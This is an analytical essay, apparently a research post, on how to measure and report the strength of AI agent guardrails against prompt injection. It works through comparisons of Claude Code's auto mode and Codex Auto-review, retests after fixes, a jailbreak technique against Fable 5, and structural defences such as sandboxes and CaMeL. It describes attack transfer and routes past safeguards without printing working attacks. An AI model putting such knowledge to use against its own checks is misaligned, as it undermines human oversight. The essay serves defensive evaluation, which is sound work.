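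The actual number of scenarios is unknown. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots, so the successes weren't spread evenly. Still, the number is probably higher than the extreme case of five, which would make the evidence of a difference strong.

*SkillShield* (2026), which tests security instructions for coding agents, shows how a small number of independent groups limits a comparison. With eight malware families, a defence that does better on every one still can't reach a two-sided p-value below 0.0078. The test also discards any family on which both defences score zero, which raises that minimum. In 11 comparisons, one defence did better on every family where their scores differed, but the result still missed the paper's significance threshold.

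The model used to develop the attacks is harder to allow for, because attacks optimised against Opus 4.7 may transfer better to one product than to the other. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by rerunning successful attacks from the contest that CAISI also analysed. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never succeeded against Opus 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against more vulnerable models.

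The choice of Opus 4.7 could therefore have favoured either company. The newer Claude models may share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, which would make their clean results more impressive. But Anthropic may also have trained them against the kinds of attacks that worked on Opus 4.7. To compare how the products fare against a determined attacker, testers would have to develop attacks against each one separately, with equal budgets.

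The models also ran at different effort settings, which control how much they reason before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol used "max" and the Claude models used "high". In the transfer experiments by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If extra reasoning also helps GPT-5.6 Sol, the settings favoured Codex, and the gap would have been wider at equal effort. But the Kimi K2 result covers only one model, and the two companies' labels needn't mean the same amount of reasoning.

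The effort setting also provides little information about Auto-review, which is a separate agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April OpenAI ran the reviewer on an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with low reasoning effort. The reviewer examines an action only when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, so it doesn't review harmful actions inside the sandbox.

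Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before the comparison was published. The result for the old version is still valid for mid-July, but customers reading the comparison couldn't tell from it which product was safer by then. Even a perfect new version could only have tied with Claude Code on this test, because no attacks on Claude Code succeeded.

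The comparison is good evidence that these attacks were more dangerous to the Codex set-up tested than to Claude Code. It is much weaker evidence about which company had the better guardrail, because most of the gap existed in the runs without guardrails. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks on Codex by 69%, while almost no attacks on Claude Code succeeded even without auto mode.

OpenAI's own tests can't settle the question. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, but those cases tested the reviewer alone, whereas the Trajectory Labs test covered the whole agent. The figure also covers only three categories of attack. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer rated the additional cases too minor to block. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with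 those ratings, so part of the drop reflects a disagreement about what counts as harm.

### Testing both guardrails on the same cases

Giving both guardrails the same cases lets testers compare them case by case. Some attacks are hard for any guardrail to stop, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty from the result. If the two guardrails' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of cases would. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra data.

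When each case ends in success or failure, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores cases in which both guardrails had the same result and checks whether the remaining cases favour one guardrail more often than chance would. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail is responsible for, used the test on two versions of the same 100 prompts. In one comparison, 52 attacks succeeded with the first version and 28 with the second. McNemar's test gives a probability of three in a million that chance alone would produce a difference that large. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give about one in a thousand. In another comparison, no attack succeeded with either version, so there were no differing results to test.

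Repeated runs also help more here than they did in bounding a single guardrail's failure rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from random variation in their answers, which averaging several runs of each question reduces. That finding comes from ordinary capability tests. Averaging also can't help when neither guardrail ever fails.

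Anthropic's study of human reviewers is a paired comparison with a clear result. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and received many permission requests, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two disagreement counts, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

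| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 806 disagreements, 800 favoured auto mode, which chance can't explain. The table also shows that adding a human reviewer would have lowered auto mode's miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

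The size of auto mode's advantage depends on the reviewers. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and they became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A developer protecting her own production database might do much better. The table also contains no harmless commands, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have beaten the testers by 910 to 0.

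Within those limits, the study supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people who click through permission requests all day. It doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker, because nobody chose the commands to get past it. An attacker would look for more commands like the 116 out of 1,053 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few dozen, auto mode's 89% block rate would be based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases, even though the human reviewers were all different people.

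### Retesting after a fix

After a fix, a developer should retry the attacks that prompted it, because a fix that doesn't stop them has failed. But their success rate afterwards can't measure how much safer the guardrail has become, because the developer knew those attacks while designing the fix and may have blocked their wording without removing the weakness they exploited.

Attacks that succeeded once also tend to do worse the second time, even if nothing has changed. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks once each, and every attack has a 10% chance of success. About 100 will succeed. If the testers rerun those 100 against the same guardrail, only about ten will succeed again, which looks like a 90% improvement. The effect was smaller in the contest data. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the model each had originally broken, many failed, but at least 50% worked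 again for the Claude and GPT models.

Testers can correct for this by rerunning the attacks on the old version alongside the new one. They can also compare the old version with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with its models. Any "improvement" in that comparison comes from the testing method.

Measuring the fix requires attacks that the developer hasn't seen. In the pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks on auto mode and kept another set back. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo retested on the held-out attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

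The held-out result is better evidence than the overall 7% miss rate, which includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If that rate also started at 12%, catching half of the missed attacks and newly missing 2% of those previously caught would bring it to about 7.8%. The improvement on unseen attacks seems to have been nearly as large as the overall one, which supports Anthropic's view that the fix did more than block the attacks it had studied.

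The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attacks, which Anthropic also leaves out. With 100 held-out attacks, auto mode would have newly caught about six and newly missed about two, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable 14% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, it would have newly caught about 60 and newly missed about 18, which would be very strong evidence. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods but gives no miss rates or counts.

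Apollo supplied both the held-out attacks and the shared ones, and the two sets were probably similar. Anthropic doesn't mention revising the held-out attacks against the improved classifier, so the retest shows progress against Apollo's kinds of attack, but not against attackers who adapt to the fix. The held-out set will also lose its value if Anthropic uses the results to guide another round of changes. Apollo plans regular campaigns for new versions of such guardrails, and each will need some new attacks.

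Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) makes the narrower claim that a new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic trained the classifier before bringing the model back.

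That sentence covers one technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to stop. The company doesn't say how many cases it tried or whether any were variations the developers hadn't seen. Showing a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent trials, and 299 rewordings of a few prompts would amount to far fewer independent trials.

The figure is also a poor measure of how much danger the fix removed. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which the company had blocked as a precaution. The new classifier introduced in the fix also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so readers can't judge whether the fix was worthwhile.

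Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong, so their verdict doesn't measure the improvement either.

Anthropic claimed the 99% only for Amazon's technique. It wrote that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, and it opened a programme for reporting them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also tied the figure to Amazon's technique and mentioned the extra false alarms. The figure doesn't support the broader claim that Fable 5 "blocks 99% of jailbreaks".

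## Deciding how much a test result can support in deployment

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how much harm to expect, and the attack success rate is only one part of that. If the agent reads $E$ hostile documents a year, each hijacks it with probability $p$, and a hijacking costs $D$ on average, the expected annual loss is

$$E \times p \times D.$$

Suppose a company's agents read ten million documents a year and 1% of them, or 100,000, contain an attack. If all 720 runs in the auto mode test are independent, the upper bound on $p$ is 0.42%, so a clean test is compatible with up to 420 hijackings a year. At $1,000 each, they would cost $420,000. If the 72 scenarios are counted as the trials instead, the upper bound is about 4,100 hijackings a year.

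These figures are upper limits. The average estimate under a uniform prior is lower, at about 0.14%, or 140 hijackings. A company can use the average for budgeting and the upper limit to check whether it could survive a bad year. With the same test result, a small firm that receives 100 hostile documents a year could expect at most about one hijacking every two years.

The multiplication assumes that the tested attacks resemble the ones the agent will face. Kaur shows that without this assumption, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in deployment, because harmful cases could be almost absent from the test but very common afterwards. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether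 the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks researchers should build one before enlarging the benchmarks.

### When one attack works on everyone

Suppose again that one attack in a thousand works two-thirds of the time and the others never work. If each of the 100,000 hostile documents contains an attack chosen at random, about 67 will succeed. If an attacker has found a working attack and puts it in every document, about 67,000 will succeed. A test would estimate the same average success rate in both cases.

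Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, noted that some weaknesses let many breaches follow the first with little effort, so that breaches come in clusters. For such attacks, a more useful estimate of the annual loss is

$$F \times R \times s \times D,$$

where $F$ is the chance that someone finds a working attack during the year, $R$ is the number of times attackers can use it before the developer stops it, and $s$ is its success rate. With a 10% chance of discovery, 20,000 uses and a success rate of two thirds, the average is about 1,300 hijackings a year. No actual year would look like that. Nine years in ten would have none, and the tenth would have about 13,000.

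A company can reduce $R$ by noticing attacks sooner and stopping them faster, even if the guardrail doesn't improve. It shouldn't count on the developer to do this, since Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on auto mode as describing intended behaviour.

### Matching the evidence to the cost of being wrong

Kaur's decision threshold, used earlier to plan the number of trials, also applies to a finished test. The rule is to deploy only if the expected loss from an unsafe release is no greater than the expected loss from an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe release would cause $L$ times as much loss as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the guardrail is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to $L$.

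Suppose someone gives even odds to an attack success rate of 1%, which she considers unsafe, and 0.5%, which she considers acceptable. After 720 independent clean trials, the odds of the unsafe rate are about 1 to 38. She should deploy if she considers an unsafe release less than 38 times as bad as a delay. If she considers it 100 times as bad, the test falls short of the 915 clean trials that Kaur requires. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the odds are 1 to 1.4, which would justify very few releases.

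She can also reduce $L$ by limiting what the agent can damage. If she removes its access to the production database and an unsafe release is then only ten times as bad as a delay, 458 clean trials are enough, half as many as she needed before.

The two rates should come from the exposure calculation. For the company with 100,000 hostile documents, a success rate of 0.5% means 500 hijackings a year, which it may find unacceptable. If it needs to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, meeting the same standard takes 9,204 clean trials. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

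### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants reached the limits of this approach decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

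Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by working back from the reliability required. Without prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. Engineers who want an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first test the system for a billion hours without a failure.

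Evidence other than testing helps less than one might hope. If a developer's last ten products all met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Engineers who test a system for a thousand hours without a failure can be confident that its typical time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed that before the test.

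Littlewood and Strigini stressed in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but as tests grow, doubts about the test software and the program that judges the results matter more. A red team that runs a million automated attacks has the same problem if nobody has measured how many successful attacks its judge misses.

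A widely used agent can need to be more reliable than testers can show, even though few agents need the reliability of a flight computer. If a product processes 100 million hostile documents a year and its developer will tolerate ten hijackings, the attack success rate must be no higher than one in ten million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent trials with no successful attacks.

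Test results are harder to apply to deployment when a guardrail faces attackers. Littlewood and colleagues argue that a measure of security should replace running time with the effort attackers spend. A guardrail may go a year without a breach because nobody seriously attacked it. Attackers also learn, share what they know and give up on methods that fail, so the pattern of attacks never becomes stable enough for testers to sample. Even a failed attempt can be valuable to them, since an attacker who has ruled out half of the possible passwords can sell that knowledge.

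Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend using probability to judge deliberate attacks, an approach some security specialists reject. They argue that a system's owner doesn't know what attackers will do and has to make decisions anyway. They seem right, but the resulting probabilities partly describe the owner's beliefs about the attackers, so the owner should revise them when the attackers change.

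### Guarantees that don't rest on counts

Some restrictions make a harmful action impossible rather than just unlikely. The evidence for them comes mainly from how the system works, so a developer doesn't need thousands of failed attacks to justify relying on them. But each guarantee is narrow and holds only under certain assumptions.

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
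|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can't change files outside it | The sandbox has no exploitable flaw | Configuration for each new capability |
| Restricted network access | The agent can contact only approved sites | Attackers can't collect data through an approved site | Tasks that need other sites stop or wait |
| Least privilege (only the permissions a task needs) | A hijacked agent can't use powers it lacks | Each tool does no more than its permission implies | Someone has to maintain the permissions |
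| Plan fixed in advance | Planted text can't add a step | The user's request is trustworthy | The agent can't change course after reading |
| Separate planning and reading models | The planner never sees hostile text | Only safe forms of output reach the planner | The planner can't use much of what the reader learns |

Anthropic built the first two into Claude Code's sandbox. The operating system enforces them, even on other programs that the agent starts. The rule Anthropic describes against changing outside files wouldn't by itself stop the agent from reading a password stored in one, so users also need to keep such secrets out of its reach.

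In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Sandboxing can also save work, because users have less reason to supervise an agent that can do little damage. According to the news site Forkast, the sandbox reduced approval requests in Claude Code by 84%.

Least privilege can require replacing familiar tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a standard command for finding files that can also run code on the files it finds. An agent that only needs to find files should get a search-only version of the command.

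"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" mainly covers the last two rows of the table. It describes six designs based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to his boss. Before it opens the calendar, the agent fixes a plan to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry then can't add a second recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

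In another design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files, and an attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice. A more flexible version uses one model to plan and use tools, and a second model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The second model might find an email address and store it under a label. The planning model can tell ordinary software to use whatever is stored there, but it never sees the text itself.

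Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines these ideas. The planning model writes a program from the user's request, and CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. If planted text changes a recipient's address, the rules can still stop private data from going to the new address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing about as many tasks. Those attacks are fixed and fairly simple, so CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than this result. The protection still depends on how good the rules are, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, claims only that they can block "some unsafe behaviours" after an attacker has corrupted the model's plan.

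Separation is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it can't know in advance what it will see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a program with branches for different situations. The screen contents can still determine which branch runs, so the system also checks the observations and stops if it detects an attack. The fixed plan limits what an attacker can make the agent do, but someone still has to test how often the check misses an attack.

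Coding agents are a difficult case too, because much of their work is reading and running other people's code. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reduces outside documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The agent then loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Even with these restrictions, the researchers call a successful injection only "unlikely".

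This kind of separation might not have stopped Rehberger's attack because, as Willison notes in his correction, the agent never followed planted instructions. A sandbox without passwords or open network access would have given the attacker's code much less to steal. But a sandbox doesn't protect the work inside it, and that work can cause harm once it leaves. For example, a hijacked agent can add a malicious package to a program that the user later installs outside the sandbox.

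These guarantees also apply to a design, which the installed product may differ from. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about mathematical proofs of software, which describe a model of the product and its surroundings. For a sandbox, testers should check the actual configuration and try the forbidden actions directly. One successful escape shows that the guarantee doesn't hold.

### How much a second layer adds

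If two guardrails each miss one attack in 1,000, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss one in a million. That holds only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula for guardrails $A$ and $B$:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average miss rates, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the miss rates for a particular attack, and the covariance measures how much the two guardrails tend to miss the same attacks.

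Suppose that 99% of attacks are easy and both guardrails catch all of them, while each misses 10% of the hard ones. Each guardrail then misses one attack in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses on hard attacks are independent, both will miss one attack in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who uses only hard attacks will get past both one time in 100.

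Showing that two layers fail independently takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a flight program vote on each output. The hourly chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they don't.

The second layer should therefore be good at stopping attacks that the first one misses. Two classifiers trained on similar attacks may well miss the same new technique, but a network restriction doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

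### How far to rely on a guardrail

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests. This is a reasonable standard because auto mode mostly replaces that user. Willison prefers auto mode to constant human approval, despite his doubts about prompt injection. Refusing to deploy it because it sometimes fails would leave many users with something worse.

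A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because users may also give the agent more to do. In the study of human reviewers, auto mode missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did. If users then exposed their agents to eight times as many dangerous commands, the benefit would disappear. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This suggests that exposure to attacks could grow, although it doesn't measure that exposure.

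The opposing position is that no classifier should serve as a security boundary. Willison agrees with Rehberger that anyone who might attract a deliberate attack should run agents in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to passwords. In its reply to Rehberger, Anthropic called the classifier a best effort, which is consistent with this position. A classifier can also make an attack worse. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

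For targeted attacks, this is by far the stronger position, because one reusable attack can defeat a classifier that performs very well on average. Classifiers are still useful because they can catch an agent's own mistakes inside a sandbox, including deleting files it has permission to change.

The companies in Vorwerck's article rely moderately on auto mode and combine it with other safeguards. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto, a business-software company, routes the agent's connections to outside tools through a controlled gateway. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, goes back to checking every action by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers and the article describes no attacks, so the article is evidence of how people use auto mode, not of how well the safeguards work.

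Their practice is sensible if the outer layers would keep the loss tolerable even when auto mode fails. A company can check this by assuming auto mode stops no attacks and asking what a hijacked agent could still do. If the agent could reach customer records or move money, a test of a few hundred attacks without a failure is not enough to justify leaving it unattended.

### When a passed test expires

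A test result applies to a particular product in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

A new model changes how often the agent attempts a harmful action, even if the guardrail stays the same, so a new test is needed when either one changes. The model can change in the middle of a session, as it did before the one successful attack in the later browser tests of auto mode.

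A new tool gives attackers another way in, and possibly another way to get data out. A new permission may leave the attack success rate unchanged but increase the damage a successful attack can do, so a decision based on the old bound can become wrong even if the bound is still valid. Changes to the deployment can also invalidate structural guarantees. For example, each site that an administrator adds to the approved list is another route by which data might leave.

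A new attack technique can make a test result out of date even if the product hasn't changed. Rerunning the old scenarios would show whether an update had made the agent more vulnerable to them, but it couldn't reveal a vulnerability to a technique that none of them used, such as Rehberger's.

How long a test result stays useful depends on how much effort attackers make, so no fixed number of months suits every product. Trajectory Labs worked on Fable 5.1 for 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If we apply Littlewood and Strigini's rule to hours of attack instead of running time, another 74 hours of similar work would have an even chance of finding one. The chance of finding none in 1,000 more hours is about 7%, and outsiders could put that many hours into attacking a popular product within days of its release.

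## Writing a claim that readers can check

Readers can judge whether a test result still applies to a product only if they know what the testers did. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a red-team test that found no failures. Most fields are statistical, and none covers the guardrail's version, the judge's error rate, the hours the attackers spent or the legitimate work the guardrail blocked. The shorter form below keeps the essentials and adds those four.

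| Field | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, agent and guardrail, their settings, and the test date | The result applies only to what the testers ran |
| Threat model | Who attacks, by what route and for what goal, and what counts as success | A different rule for success gives a different rate |
| Source of attacks | Who wrote them, against which system, and whether the developer had seen them | Familiar or transferred attacks may be weak |
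| Unit and count | Successes and trials as whole numbers, in the unit of the claim | A percentage hides the size of the test |
| Repeats | Runs per scenario, with results for each scenario | Repeated runs add less information than new scenarios |
| Judge | Who or what scored the runs, and the share of known successes it recognised | A missed success looks like a blocked attack |
| Positive control | How often the same attacks succeed without the guardrail | The attacks may have been unable to work |
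| Budget | Attempts, hours, money, skill and access | Attackers may try harder than the testers did |
| Adaptivity | What the attackers changed after seeing the guardrail respond | Fixed attacks miss many weaknesses |
| Bound | The upper confidence bound and the population it covers | Zero successes doesn't mean a zero rate |
| Legitimate work blocked | Tasks completed with and without the guardrail, and requests for approval | A guardrail can stop attacks by stopping everything |

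The form omits Kaur's evidentiary threshold because it depends on how a particular buyer weighs an unsafe release against a delay, and buyers can set their own thresholds.

### What official guidance covers

Several public bodies have published guidance that supports parts of this form, though mostly for other kinds of test. In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST issued a draft that covers only automated benchmarks. NIST describes the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's advice on reporting, which is to quantify the uncertainty, consider giving results for each test item as well as totals, release transcripts, and qualify the claims. All of this advice also suits red-team tests.

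A second NIST document, summarised in the agency's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a guardrail, this is the difference between "these attacks failed" and "attacks like these rarely succeed". NIST wants evaluators to say which quantity they are estimating and under what assumptions. It also demonstrates a type of statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. If no attack succeeds, the results contain no variation to separate, so a red team has to state the correlation it assumes between repeated attempts at the same attack.

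*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample and keeping test questions private. The network's members are ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. The paper excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Staged successes are a better check on a red team's judge than a representative sample.

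The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers red-teaming. It asks a developer to state first what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and plans are sufficient. The guidance is about users who misuse a model, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. The same steps still work, but the developer has to require that the safeguards protect the user's data and money.

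The documents also differ on what the main result should be. Kaur's template leads to a bound on a success rate. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, uses red-teaming to estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards. A company that expects many careless attacks needs the rate, while one that expects a single determined attacker needs the effort estimate. Reports should give both, since testers already have the numbers.

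False alarms get less attention. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless prompts. That is enough for a chatbot, but an agent can also finish half a task, or stop and ask its user what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval. A guardrail could stop every attack in a test by referring each dangerous action to the user, but it would protect few people in practice because users approve nearly all such requests.

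The Princeton researchers also object that NIST's draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. When no attack in a test succeeds, severity matters mainly in how the testers defined success, so they should say which lesser harms they counted as failed attacks.

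Writers may soon have a common vocabulary for the threat-model field. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that classifies attacks on agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

### What published evaluations leave out

Kaur's small, preliminary review of nine developer documents found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. Larger audits of AI evaluations in general have found similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 102,000 published results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every group of results from agent tests lacked the evaluation plan and its limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark,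 the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably understate how much researchers report. Reuel and colleagues relied largely on software that collects results from databases and leaderboards, so a setting described only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. But *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined the full text of academic papers and also found large gaps. Only 18.4% of the papers stated when the test took place, and 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on.

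For agents, the most common problem is that companies publish nothing about safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four, including Claude Code, had a system card specific to the agent. Anthropic's account of the auto mode test is therefore much better than usual, despite the gaps described below.

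### An invented test, from plan to sentence

Suppose a company wants to test a filter that protects its email agent from planted instructions. The company lists 400 scenarios, each combining a user's task, an attacker's goal and an entry point, and an outsider draws 50 at random. Two experienced testers get 20 hours each, or about 48 minutes of combined time per scenario. They attack the live agent with the filter on, see its replies and revise their attacks. They then run their best attack for each scenario three times with the filter on and three times with it off. A script counts an attack as successful if a customer's data reaches the attacker's address.

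The company wants to rule out a 10% success rate across scenarios. That takes 46 scenarios if the plan allows for one success, so 50 is enough.

No attack succeeds with the filter on, either in the final runs or during the 40 hours of preparation. With the filter off, the attacks succeed at least once in 30 of the 50 scenarios. The script recognises all 59 thefts that the company staged to test it. In a separate run without attacks, the agent completes 44 of the 50 user tasks with the filter and 46 without it.

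For 50 scenarios with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%. A cautious allowance for thefts that the script might miss raises it to 7.6%. The control shows that the filter had an effect, because the attack succeeded only without the filter in 30 scenarios and only with it in none. If the filter made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about once in a billion tests. In the other 20 scenarios, the attacks failed even without the filter, so the company can't say that the filter blocked 50 attacks.

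The strongest claim these data support is something like this:

> Two experienced testers spent 20 hours each attacking version 3.1 of our email agent with its filter on. We drew 50 scenarios at random from a list of 400 and ran each one three times. The attacks succeeded in none of them. With the filter off, the same attacks succeeded in 30 of the 50. We are 95% confident that these testers would succeed in fewer than 8% of the scenarios on our list if they spent the same time on each.

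The random draw justifies extending the result to the other 350 scenarios. Nothing in the design justifies extending it to other testers.

The claim "Fewer than 2% of attacks get past our filter" is too strong. The 2% figure assumes the 150 runs were independent, and "attacks" includes methods that neither tester thought of.

"Expert attackers can't break our filter" is a worse claim. With only two experts, the upper bound on the share of similar experts who would succeed is 78%. Even if successes come at a constant rate, 40 hours without one can't rule out an average of one success every 13 hours.

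### The 720 attempts in the same form

Anthropic's announcement contains enough information to fill in much of the form for the auto mode test.

| Field | What the announcement gives | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode, with three models at high effort and a custom browser integration | Versions of the classifier and probe, and exact test dates |
| Threat model | Indirect prompt injection leading to irreversible harm | How Trajectory Labs chose the scenarios |
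| Source of attacks | Optimised against Opus 4.7, with the scenarios held out from Anthropic | Number of techniques, and success rate against Opus 4.7 |
| Unit and count | 0 of 72 scenarios for each model | How much the scenarios had in common |
| Repeats | Ten runs per scenario | Results by scenario where attacks succeeded |
| Judge | Nothing | Who or what judged, and how many successes it missed |
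| Positive control | 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode off, and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | Which Claude models the successes came from |
| Budget | Ten attempts per scenario | Testers' number, skill, hours and costs |
| Adaptivity | No attacks optimised against the tested models | Whether testers ever tried adapting to auto mode |
| Bound | None, but 4.1% of scenarios follows from the counts | Whether the scenarios represent a wider population |
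| Legitimate work blocked | Nothing for this test | User tasks completed, and how testers handled approval requests |

The success rate against Opus 4.7 would be especially useful. If the attacks usually worked on that model, the zero would show that the newer systems resist attacks that their predecessor did not. If the attacks rarely worked on it, the zero may only reflect attacks that were weak against Claude.

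A version of the claim that includes the main limits would still fit in a paragraph:

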